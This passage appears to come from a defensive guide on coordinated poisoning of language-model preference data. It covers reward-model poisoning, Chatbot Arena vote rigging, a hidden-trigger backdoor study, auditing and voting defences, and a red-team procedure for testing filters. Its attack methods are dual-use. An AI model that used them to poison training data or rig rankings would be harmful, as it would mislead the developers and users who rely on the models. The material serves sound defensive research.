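Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples. If nine models split 100 pairs about a medicine, each trains on about 11. If they split only nine pairs, each trains on about one, so five false labels, each in a different group, can decide the majority vote.

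Wang, Levine and Feizi argue that every defence faces a similar limit. Their "lethal dose" conjecture concerns an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can add or remove samples. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to answer a question accurately, no defence can tolerate more than some unspecified constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of size N.

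They proved it for several simplified tasks. In one, the answer to each question reveals nothing about any other, so the learner has to memorise every answer. Isolated facts about rare medicines are similar. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 samples covers 1,000 unrelated medicines equally. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random samples before it is likely to see one about a particular medicine, so the limit is on the order of 100,000/1,000 = 100 poisoned samples, which is also the number of samples about that medicine. As with the 51 flipped labels in an earlier example, adding data about other medicines does not raise the limit.

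The proof applies only to learners without prior knowledge of the answer. If someone swapped "four" and "eight" throughout the training labels for this medicine, such a learner's answers would have to swap too. A language model that already knew the dose would not behave that way, so it could withstand more poison on this topic. A model that can work out the dose from related facts could have the same advantage.

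If a model can learn from fewer examples, the developer can divide the data into more groups, each of which adds a vote. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training image classifiers on altered copies of their images, a common way of getting more from limited data. At similar accuracy, the voting method could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs.

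The general claim is still a conjecture about changing the answer to one chosen question. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacks meant to damage a model's overall performance, since poison that changes one answer may not affect another.

### Separate data for the reward model and the language model

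The attack in *Best-of-Venom* poisoned public preference data that was used twice in training. The language model learned to imitate the preferred answers, and a reward model learned from the full pairs. In each later round, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the chosen answers.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested a case where only the language model's data were poisoned. They had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. Early in training, the reward model rarely chose answers with the mention the attackers wanted, even when some were available. This changed only once most of the answers contained the mention. The researchers therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's. They did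 not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well using separate sources would work over several rounds.

Poisoning only the reward model also has limits, because a reward model can promote only what the language model writes. Every attack succeeded when the language model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was applied. At that rate, a set of 32 answers would include at least one with the mention 82% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. If the language model produced the mention once in 1,000 answers, that chance would be 3%. A poisoned reward model would likewise have few chances to select a false dose that the language model almost never gives, but it could often select a common misconception.

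Separating the two data sources helps only if the colluders can't contribute to both. Two datasets built from the same forum's votes, or labelled by the same outsourcing firm, could contain the same false preferences. DPO can't use this defence in the same way, because it has no separate reward model to check the language model's answers.

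## What do trusted labels, identity checks and expert review add?

A few trusted labels can show which of two groups is honest, even when colluders are the majority, but only on topics those labels cover. Identity checks and random assignment make a false majority harder to build. Expert review can save honest corrections that a filter would delete.

### A short list and a few trusted labels

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what a program can learn when most of its data may be bad. They assume that a fraction α of the data points are drawn independently from the distribution of interest and that the rest can be anything. When α is one half, two opposite conclusions can fit the same data.

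They get around this by returning several answers. A problem is "list-decodable" if an efficient algorithm can produce at most m candidate answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. Suppose 40 honest annotators put the safe limit at about four tablets and 60 colluders put it at eight. The average is 6.4, which neither group gave, but a list-decoding algorithm would return both four and eight.

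Bad data that resemble the honest data can shift the result only a little. To shift it a lot, they must differ enough to form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can report as another candidate. The list can be short because the dataset can hold at most 1/α separate groups as large as the honest one, or five when α is 0.2.

In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the developer also has a few verified points known to come from the honest distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes roughly log m verified points. For example, if each check rules out half the remaining candidates, three checks are enough to choose among eight.

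The chosen answer can only be as good as the best one on the list. For estimating an average when α is at most one half, Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced low-accuracy lists, so the semi-verified answers based on them were also inaccurate.

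The list is useless for a single preference pair, because it would contain both possible labels. It becomes useful when the same annotators judge many pairs. Suppose one group of accounts gives false answers on ten topics. If the developer treats each topic separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. If the developer instead groups annotators by how they vote, only two candidate sets remain, and one trusted label on any of the ten topics can be enough to reject the colluders' answers on all of them. Colluders could avoid this by using different accounts for each topic.

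Preference data fit the theory poorly in two other ways. First, the verified points must come from the same distribution as the honest data, so the theorem is about recovering what honest annotators think. If most of them prefer eight tablets because that answer sounds more confident, a pharmacist's label is not typical of honest opinion. Second, randomly chosen trusted labels can miss the pairs on which candidate reward models differ. If two models differ on only 1% of pairs, a developer needs about 300 such labels for a 95% chance that at least one falls on those pairs, whereas a single label chosen from the right topic would be enough.

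*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) studies a setting closer to preference data. It allows most crowd workers to be adversarial but assumes they can corrupt only the labels, since whoever runs the project often controls the items. That assumption fits hired annotators who judge pairs supplied by the developer, but not the attacker in *Best-of-Venom*, who adds whole pairs, or chatbot users who write their own prompts.

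### How many labels to audit

In practice, developers can get trusted labels by auditing, which means having someone reliable check a sample of labels against outside evidence. If the auditor sees only disputed pairs, the audit will miss any poison on which the whole panel agreed. A random audit can find it. If the developer audits each label with probability a, the chance of auditing at least one of n poisoned labels is

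1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If the auditor recognises every false label, a 2% audit has an 86.7% chance of catching at least one of 100 poisoned labels. If the auditor recognises only half of them, and the misses are independent, the chance falls to 63.4%, the same as if the developer had audited 1% of the data. But an auditor who doesn't know the dose, and doesn't look it up, will miss every false label about it. If there is a 50% chance that the auditor misses them all, and the auditor otherwise recognises every one, the chance of catching any is 43.4%.

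An audit can also catch a false label without revealing the attack. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned, a 2% audit checks about 200. If 10% of the honest labels are wrong, it will find about 20 honest mistakes and two poisoned labels. Two errors about the same medicine, both in favour of the higher dose, would be a good reason to check every label on that topic. The audit has a 59.7% chance of including at least two poisoned labels. If the developer only corrects the errors the audit finds, about 98 poisoned labels will remain.

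Auditing a fixed number of labels per topic protects rare topics much better. The table compares two ways to divide about 200 checks among 10,000 pairs covering 100 topics of very different sizes. It gives the calculated chance of auditing at least one poisoned label when 60% of a topic's labels are poisoned.

| Size of topic | Poisoned labels | Random 2% of all labels | Two labels from every topic |
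| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 60 | 70.2% | 84.2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | Over 99.9% | 84.0% |

Once colluders hold a majority on a topic, the number of checks needed to find them hardly depends on the topic's size. But the topics have to be narrow, because two checks on "medicine" would probably miss an attack on one drug.

Audits work best on questions with a factual answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four motivated computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who disagrees with an annotator on such a question hasn't shown that the annotator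 is wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers could hide their votes among these questions.

### What fake accounts cost

The closest measurements of organised false preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from these votes. High rankings are good publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat.

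Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers to estimate the cost of manipulation. If an attack takes N actions and each account may take m of them, then

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the models.

Without any defences, one account is enough, and the main cost is about $440 for a tool that recognises which model wrote an answer. The site already had some defences, and in January 2025 it said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

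Random assignment makes an attack take much more work. In a simulation based on the site's past votes, moving the third-ranked model to first place took 1,668 votes, but the attacker had to go through about 110,000 comparisons because the target appeared in so few. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, that would take 1,100 accounts. Huang and colleagues also estimate that rejecting reused prompts would add about $2.20 per comparison, or $242,000 for this attack.

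*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around both obstacles. The Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores, so votes on other models also affect the target's rank, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for the target to appear. With 20,000 simulated votes, rigging only the target's comparisons raised it by four places on average, while rigging every comparison raised it by about ten. Their tool for identifying models also worked on new prompts without retraining, so the extra $2.20 may be avoidable.

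In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent the live site 100 automated queries and got past its bot checks. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the rankings. A fifth of the answers came from a model family that its developer released two days later. The researchers suspect that the site was showing those models more often to collect enough votes, which would also give an attacker more chances to vote for them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's current policy, still allows extra comparisons for new and leading models. Arena reweights votes so that the extra comparisons don't bias the scores, but reweighting can't correct false votes.

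Developers who hire annotators have more control over who judges what. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), a study of how to pay crowd workers for effort, recommends assigning tasks at random and shuffling their ID numbers. This stops workers from coordinating by task number, for example by giving one answer on odd-numbered tasks and the other on even-numbered ones. Workers can still coordinate using a rule about content, such as "always prefer eight tablets".

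A limit on how many labels each account can submit works better per topic than in total. An account allowed 300 labels in total could supply all 60 poisoned pairs in the earlier medicine example, but with a limit of three per topic, the attackers would need 20 accounts. The same limit would stop a pharmacist from making a fourth correction on a topic, so a developer might exempt people whose licences it has checked.

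### Filtering votes on the leaderboard

Min and colleagues also tested a model-agreement filter on the rigged votes. The filter discards any vote against a model whose chance of winning, based on its past record, is above a cutoff. With a 90% cutoff, the two strongest attacks raised the target ten and nine places. With a stricter 70% cutoff, they still raised it six and seven places.

The filter also deletes honest votes. If one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes should go to the weaker model, and a 70% cutoff removes all of them. The stronger model would then win every remaining vote. If the weaker model's developer improved it, the filter would discard the first evidence of the improvement.

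Adaptive attackers can also evade tests that look for suspicious users. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with the usual pattern. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. The site could publish slightly inaccurate scores and look for users whose votes reflect the errors, but this would make the public ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that an attacker using one method could reduce the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of their votes normally, while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank.

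Attackers may not need false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added copies of real votes from a language in which the target model did well, up to about 10% of a dataset of more than 100,000 votes. Adding votes from Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. An audit of individual labels would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation was in the choice of questions. Attackers could likewise submit only honest preference comparisons in which the more confident answer is correct, which might teach the reward model to favour confidence.

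Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. But each vote in a rarely used language would then count for more, so attackers could gain influence there with fewer votes. The right groups are also hard to identify. When the researchers sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, the same method still raised models by up to 14 places.

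These changes in rank can make manipulation look more powerful than it is, because many models have nearly equal scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing two of 57,477 votes. Changing what a reward model has learned about a medicine could be much harder than swapping two nearly tied models.

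### Specialists who look like colluders

Another defence is to look for annotators who share unusual answers. Suppose ordinary annotators each disagree with the majority on 10% of pairs, independently. The chance that two particular annotators both disagree with the majority on five given pairs is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Two colluders could easily do this, but so could two pharmacists who know the correct dose when most annotators don't. The test shows that their answers have a common cause, which could be collusion or shared expertise.

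Trusted labels can help tell these cases apart. If an audit shows that the shared answers are correct, the two workers are probably specialists. If the answers are wrong, the workers may be colluding, or the same website may have misled them both. Some workers also copy each other without meaning to plant a false result. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites research on detecting this "non-adversarial" collusion.

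Peer review has a similar problem, because reviewers in the same field naturally want to review each other's papers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated a pool of reviewers in which 5% colluded to get assigned to particular papers. It tested four kinds of detector, each set to flag 5% of honest reviewers. None scored above 0.322 on F1, which combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In a pool of 1,000, a score of 0.322 would mean catching about 19 of 50 colluders while flagging about 48 honest reviewers.

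One detector looked for unusual bidding and scored zero against every strategy that used pairs of colluders. When the partners worked on similar topics, their bids looked normal. Another detector looked for pairs who bid on each other's papers. It scored 0.156 against the simplest strategy, but only 0.032 when the colluders added a third member. Annotation platforms don't have bids between authors and reviewers, so these figures don't directly apply to them. But they do suggest that developers should audit a flagged person's labels before excluding that person.

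### Holding disputed labels for review

If a developer holds disputed pairs out of training instead of deleting them, any corrections among them can still be used later. But the number of disputes makes them hard to review. At the rates in *Diverging Preferences*, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would have thousands of disputed pairs, and only 500 to 600 of those would involve errors in the answers, where an expert is most likely to help.

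Colluders could overload the expert reviewers by disagreeing with correct labels. If the developer then used the majority label for every pair the experts hadn't reached, the colluders' false majority labels could enter the training data. Leaving pairs awaiting review out of training avoids this, though attackers could still delay correct labels.

Asking annotators for reasons makes review easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it would also encourage careless voters to think harder or abstain. Colluders can write plausible reasons, so a source the reviewer can check is more useful. The pharmacist can point to the medicine's official label, while the nine accounts would have to find or fabricate a source that lists eight. The reviewer should judge the source without seeing the vote count, since a nine-to-one majority may influence even an expert.

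The developer should record an expert's verdict alongside the original labels. If it keeps the votes, the reasons, the source and the date, it can find the affected pairs when a safety agency changes the limit. It can also check whether the same accounts keep backing claims that experts reject.

If a dispute is about taste or values, there may be no correct verdict, and the developer can record the split instead. Zhao and colleagues argue that split votes are not noise. An even split between two answers is evidence that they are about equally good, and a reward model trained on it will learn to score them equally.

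### The surprisingly popular answer

When no expert is available, a developer can ask annotators to predict each other's votes, as in the Philadelphia example. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) calls an answer "surprisingly popular" when it gets a larger share of votes than people predicted.

Suppose 100 honest annotators judge the medicine question, and 60 choose eight tablets while 40 choose four. Those who chose eight expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who chose four know that the error is common and expect 75% to choose eight. The average prediction for eight is therefore

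0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%.

Only 60% actually chose eight, so four is surprisingly popular and wins, although most people voted against it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. The method can help experts as well as amateurs. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that same knowledge repeatedly.

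In the medicine example, 25 colluders are enough to reverse the result. If they join the 100 annotators, vote for eight and predict that nobody else will, eight gets 68% of the votes, more than the average prediction of 67.2%, so the false answer wins. If they instead predicted 84%, the honest annotators' average, it would take 151 colluders.

The method is easier to manipulate when the honest majority is right. Suppose 80 of the 100 honest annotators choose four and 20 choose eight, and on average they predict that 25% will choose eight. Six colluders can then make eight the surprisingly popular answer by voting for it and predicting that nobody else will. Under majority voting, it would take 61 colluders to make eight win.

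Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging dishonest predictions with a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. But attackers may care more about the label than the payment. In the last example, they wouldn't have to lie about their predictions, because seven colluders who predicted 25% would be enough.

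## How can a team test its own filter against coordinated poison?

A team can plant false labels and honest corrections in a copy of its preference data, run its filter and count how many of each the filter keeps. It can then train a model on the remaining pairs and see whether the model gives the false answers. Researchers who study attacks on other machine-learning systems have worked out most of the method.

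The central advice of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is to test a defence against someone who knows how it works. The paper retested 12 defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### The procedure

The team should work on an isolated copy of its data and delete the poisoned models afterwards. The false answers should be harmless in case a model leaks, so the medicine dose would be a bad choice. The year a minor bridge opened would be a good one, since the team can check it in a reference work and a wrong answer would hurt nobody.

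1. Write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and set a budget of accounts and labels.
2. Choose topics whose answers the team can check.
3. Plant coordinated poison and honest corrections, and keep a list of both where the filter cannot read it.
4. Freeze the filter, including its cutoffs.
5. Run the whole filter on the copy.
6. Train the model in the usual way.
7. Measure what the filter kept and how the model behaves.

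The first step is to state a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without one, no experiment can properly contradict a claim that a defence works. Their guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, covers testing defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err. For preference data, the team has to say how many accounts the attacker controls, how many labels each can submit, and whether the accounts can choose their tasks or write the answers.

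Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that the developer can easily replace and the attacker can't extract. The list of hidden repeat questions could qualify, because a developer can draw a new list for each batch. A fixed agreement cutoff is a worse secret, because attackers can estimate it by watching which accounts lose work.

The topics should include facts that the model already knows and facts that it doesn't, since knowledge from pretraining can outweigh poison. Some should cover questions that ordinary annotators often get wrong, because those questions draw honest corrections even without an attack. The team should then split the topics at random, using one half to develop the filter and the other only for the final test.

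It is better to test the filter on poison mixed with preferences from real annotators than from simulated ones. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. When the researchers retested one detector, it caught every attacker on two simple image datasets but none on a set of handwriting from thousands of people, because the honest contributions to that set varied so much that the malicious ones blended in. Simulated annotators who all behave alike could make a preference filter look as good as that detector did on the simple datasets.

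If a filter trains its own reward models, the team has to retrain them on the poisoned copy. If the team reused scores from the clean data, the poison could not influence the filter during the test, although it could in real use.

### Five arms and two controls

The test needs five versions of the dataset, called arms. All five contain the same honest corrections. Four also contain an attack, each with the same number of false labels.

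| Arm | What the tester plants | What the team learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | No false labels | How many corrections the filter removes without an attack |
| Random flips | False labels on randomly chosen pairs | Whether the filter catches ordinary slips |
| Independent bad annotators | Annotators who each repeat a different error | Whether it catches steady errors that nobody else shares |
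| Coordinated poison | Annotators who all support the same false answers | Whether agreement protects false labels |
| Informed coordinated poison | Coordinated poison planned by a tester who knows the filter | What an adaptive attacker could achieve |

The team can add a version of the random-flip arm where all the flips are on the attacked topics but can favour different wrong answers. This would help separate the effect of agreement from the effect of concentrating the flips on a few topics.

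The team runs each arm through the pipeline three times: with the filter, with no filter, and with random deletion of as many pairs as the filter removed. If the filter removes whole annotators, the random control should too. The run without a filter shows whether the attack works. If coordinated poison doesn't change the model's answers in that run, a good result with the filter isn't evidence that the filter stops the attack.

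A random-deletion control is necessary because removing data can change a model regardless of which pairs are removed. In PrefCleanBench, one cleaning rule drops prompts whose subject tags the selected data already cover, without looking at which answer the annotator chose. It still raised the average reward score on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li's main comparison doesn't include random deletion, so some of the gains they report for other filters may also have little to do with finding wrong labels.

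Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did include such a control in *Phantom Transfer*. They tested filters on an attack that uses ordinary-looking training examples to make a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. When they removed a random 10% of the examples, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite 64% of the time. When they instead used a language model with a full description of the attack to filter the examples, GPT-4.1 did so 66% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because that filter removed only 1.4% of the examples.

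### A tester who knows the filter

The informed tester starts by asking why the filter might fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers did this for thirteen defences, reading each paper and its code for possible weaknesses and then building attacks around them. A tester who read the HelpSteer panel rule this way would notice that three identical scores always survive the trimming. For a reward-gap filter, they would notice that the scoring model learns from the poison.

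Someone other than the filter's designer should probably play the attacker. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked on a defence for a long time can easily assume it works, especially when the first attacks fail. They also recommend trying different kinds of attack, because near-copies of one attack add little. The final test should include attacks that the team did not use to develop the filter.

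A team also needs to check that its attack can find a weakness when one exists. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) altered defended image classifiers so that each was certain to have a weakness, then checked whether the attack from the original evaluation could find it. The attack failed in 11 of 13 published evaluations, so those evaluations could not tell a strong defence from a weak one.

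For preference data, the team could build a deliberately bad filter that keeps every label that agrees with the majority on its pair. It would then attack that filter with enough accounts to form the majority. If the false answers still don't reach the trained model, the attack is too weak or the test has a bug.

### Varying the global and local poison share

The team should vary the poison share of the whole dataset separately from the poison share within the attacked topics. The table shows four designs for a dataset with 100 topics of 100 pairs each.

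| Where the tester puts the poison | Global share | Local share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 pairs on each of 5 topics | 3% | 60% |
| 6 pairs on each of 50 topics | 3% | 6% |
| 60 pairs on 1 topic | 0.6% | 60% |
| 6 pairs on each of 10 topics | 0.6% | 6% |

If the filter fails only in the two designs with a 60% local share, concentration is the problem. If it fails in both designs with a 3% global share, the total amount of poison matters more.

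Dataset size matters too, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the outcome depended on the share of poisoned examples. They contrast this with earlier work in which it depended on the absolute number. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the same share can have different effects as the amount of clean data changes.

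Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen an attack. They tried to give a model the hidden habit of answering in German whenever a user was called Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time. They suggest that the clean examples, which didn't include the name Michael, helped the model connect it with answering in German.

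So a team should train on the full mixture, not on the poison alone. In a set of 30,000 examples, Clarke and colleagues saw the rate of German answers peak at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fall to zero when all of it was. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack is probably flawed if it succeeds less often with a larger budget. A dip at high poison shares is therefore worth investigating, but Clarke's result shows that it doesn't prove the test is broken. With a direct attack on one fact and no hidden trigger, more poison should usually help the attacker.

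### What to measure

The team should record retention separately for the planted poison and the planted corrections. It should also record the change in poison share from before to after filtering, both overall and on the attacked topics. Finally, it should record the change in target behaviour, which is how much more often the trained model gives the false answer than a model from the clean arm.

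Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, of which 300 are coordinated poison and 100 are honest corrections. The numbers are hypothetical. The last column gives the expected result of deleting the same number of pairs at random.

| Group | Before | After the filter | Retention | After random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated poison | 300 | 285 | 95% | 240 |
| Honest corrections | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80 |
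| Other pairs | 9,600 | 7,680 | 80% | 7,685 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,005 | 80% | 8,005 |

The filter removed 1,995 pairs, a fifth of the data, of which 15 were poison and 60 were corrections. This raised poison's share of the data from 3.0% to 3.56%, and the number of poisoned pairs per correction from 3 to 7.1. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have left poison's share at 3.0% and kept twice as many corrections.

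The change on the attacked topics is larger. If the 400 planted pairs are the only ones about those topics, the poison share there rises from 75% to 87.7%. A reward model trained only on these labels would put the false answer ahead by 1.10 points (ln 3) before filtering and 1.96 points (ln 7.1) after.

A filter can retain most of the poison without favouring it. In one test by Draganov and colleagues, a language model looked for suspicious themes and removed matching examples. It removed at most 1.2% of the examples in each of four poisoned datasets, but 7.8% of those in a clean one. The same filter had caught every example of an older, cruder attack, so it could detect some poison.

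If the filter has an adjustable cutoff, the team can use the development topics to plot poison retention against correction retention at every setting, then choose one setting and freeze it.

A team can also measure the trained model's behavior, which retention alone doesn't determine. Fu and colleagues measure an attack's success by comparing the poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean data, and a team can make the same comparison here. Suppose that after filtering, the model gives the false answer to 31% of test questions in the coordinated arm and 4% in the clean arm, a difference of 27 percentage points. With random deletion instead, the figures are 22% and 4%, a difference of 18 points. In this invented example, the filter strengthened the attack by nine points relative to random deletion.

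Fu and colleagues also check that a poisoned model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A team testing its own filter could similarly ask the model about topics that nobody attacked, to see whether the filter or the poison had damaged the model more widely.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the filter catches all of 300 planted false labels. If it actually misses a fraction p of such labels, and each label is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no misses is

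(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

Labels from colluders are not independent trials. If one script produces 300 labels, they get similar scores, and the filter may catch all of them or none. The campaign (all the accounts that push one false answer) may then count as a single trial. The table gives the upper bound when the campaigns are independent and the filter catches every one.

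| Campaigns, all caught | 95% upper bound on the share of campaigns missed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When the labels in a campaign are only partly alike, the effective number of independent labels lies between the number of campaigns and the total number of labels. A common approximation divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per campaign and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten campaigns of 30 labels and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 labels count as about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. A team that has seen no failures can't estimate the correlation from its results, so counting campaigns is safer.

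The measured survival rate of honest corrections is also uncertain. If 40 of 100 independent corrections survive, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. The uncertainty is greater if the 100 corrections concern only ten facts.

These bounds also assume that future attacks resemble a random draw from the tested ones, but attackers look for cases where the filter fails. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker may find it by searching. A team therefore still needs the informed tester, even if it runs more random campaigns.

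Training costs the most. Five arms with three treatments make 15 datasets, and training three times on each makes 45 runs. A team can save money by running the filter on many campaigns but training on only a few. It can use small models during development, but the final test should use the model it plans to release, because vulnerability varied widely among the models Fu and colleagues tested.

### Results that mislead

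Many published evaluations use attacks that are too easy. About 40% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed relied on simple attacks, such as flipped labels or random noise. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are suited to independent errors, so a filter can pass a test with random flips and still fail against coordinated poison.

Easy data can also hide a weakness. Khan and colleagues made a fifth of the participants malicious and combined everyone's contributions with a trimmed mean. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on the MNIST digits and by up to 50% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. About 30% of the papers they reviewed had used only MNIST. A preference test limited to questions that every annotator can answer would have the same fault.

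Average accuracy can improve while the poison share rises. In the 10,000-pair case, suppose that 1,500 of the other 9,600 labels are honest mistakes and that the filter removes 1,200 of them. The overall share of wrong labels then falls from 18% to 7.3%. A team looking only at this figure would conclude that the filter works very well.

Averages over topics have a similar flaw. A poison retention of 20% could mean that the filter keeps a fifth of the poison on each of ten topics, or all of it on two and none on the other eight. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averages over randomly chosen targets obscure the worst case, and that defenders should identify their most vulnerable examples in advance. The team should therefore report retention separately for each topic.

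The team should also combine the results of different attacks topic by topic. If three attacks each succeed on a different four of 12 topics, each has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who could pick the right one for each topic would succeed on all 12.

Choosing a filter's settings on the final test makes the filter look better than it is. Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for the reward-gap filter and reported the best result. That gives a fair idea of the method's potential, but a developer has to choose one rate before seeing the outcome. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to a model's test data, which loses its value once developers have tuned on it.

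### Matching repairs to failures

The arms help locate the cause of a failure. The likely causes below are starting points for investigation, since two different problems can produce the same pattern.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Repair to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter catches random flips but keeps coordinated poison | It relies on agreement within the poisoned data | Trusted labels on the topic, or a scoring model trained on separate data |
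| The filter removes corrections even in the clean arm | Honest majorities are wrong on some topics | Expert review of disputed pairs instead of deletion |
| Only the informed tester's poison survives | Attackers can plan around the rule | Random assignment and limits on labels per account and topic |
| Poison survives only at a high local share | Colluders can outvote honest annotators on a small topic | Audits with a fixed number of checks per topic |
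| The filter does no better than random deletion | Its scores don't identify false labels on these topics | A different filter for this purpose |
| The filter removes most of the poison, but the model still gives the false answer | A few surviving labels are enough | More honest labels on the topic, and a check of the trained model before release |

Once the team changes the filter, the old informed attack is out of date. The tester needs to study the new version and plan another attack, and the team needs final topics it hasn't used before.
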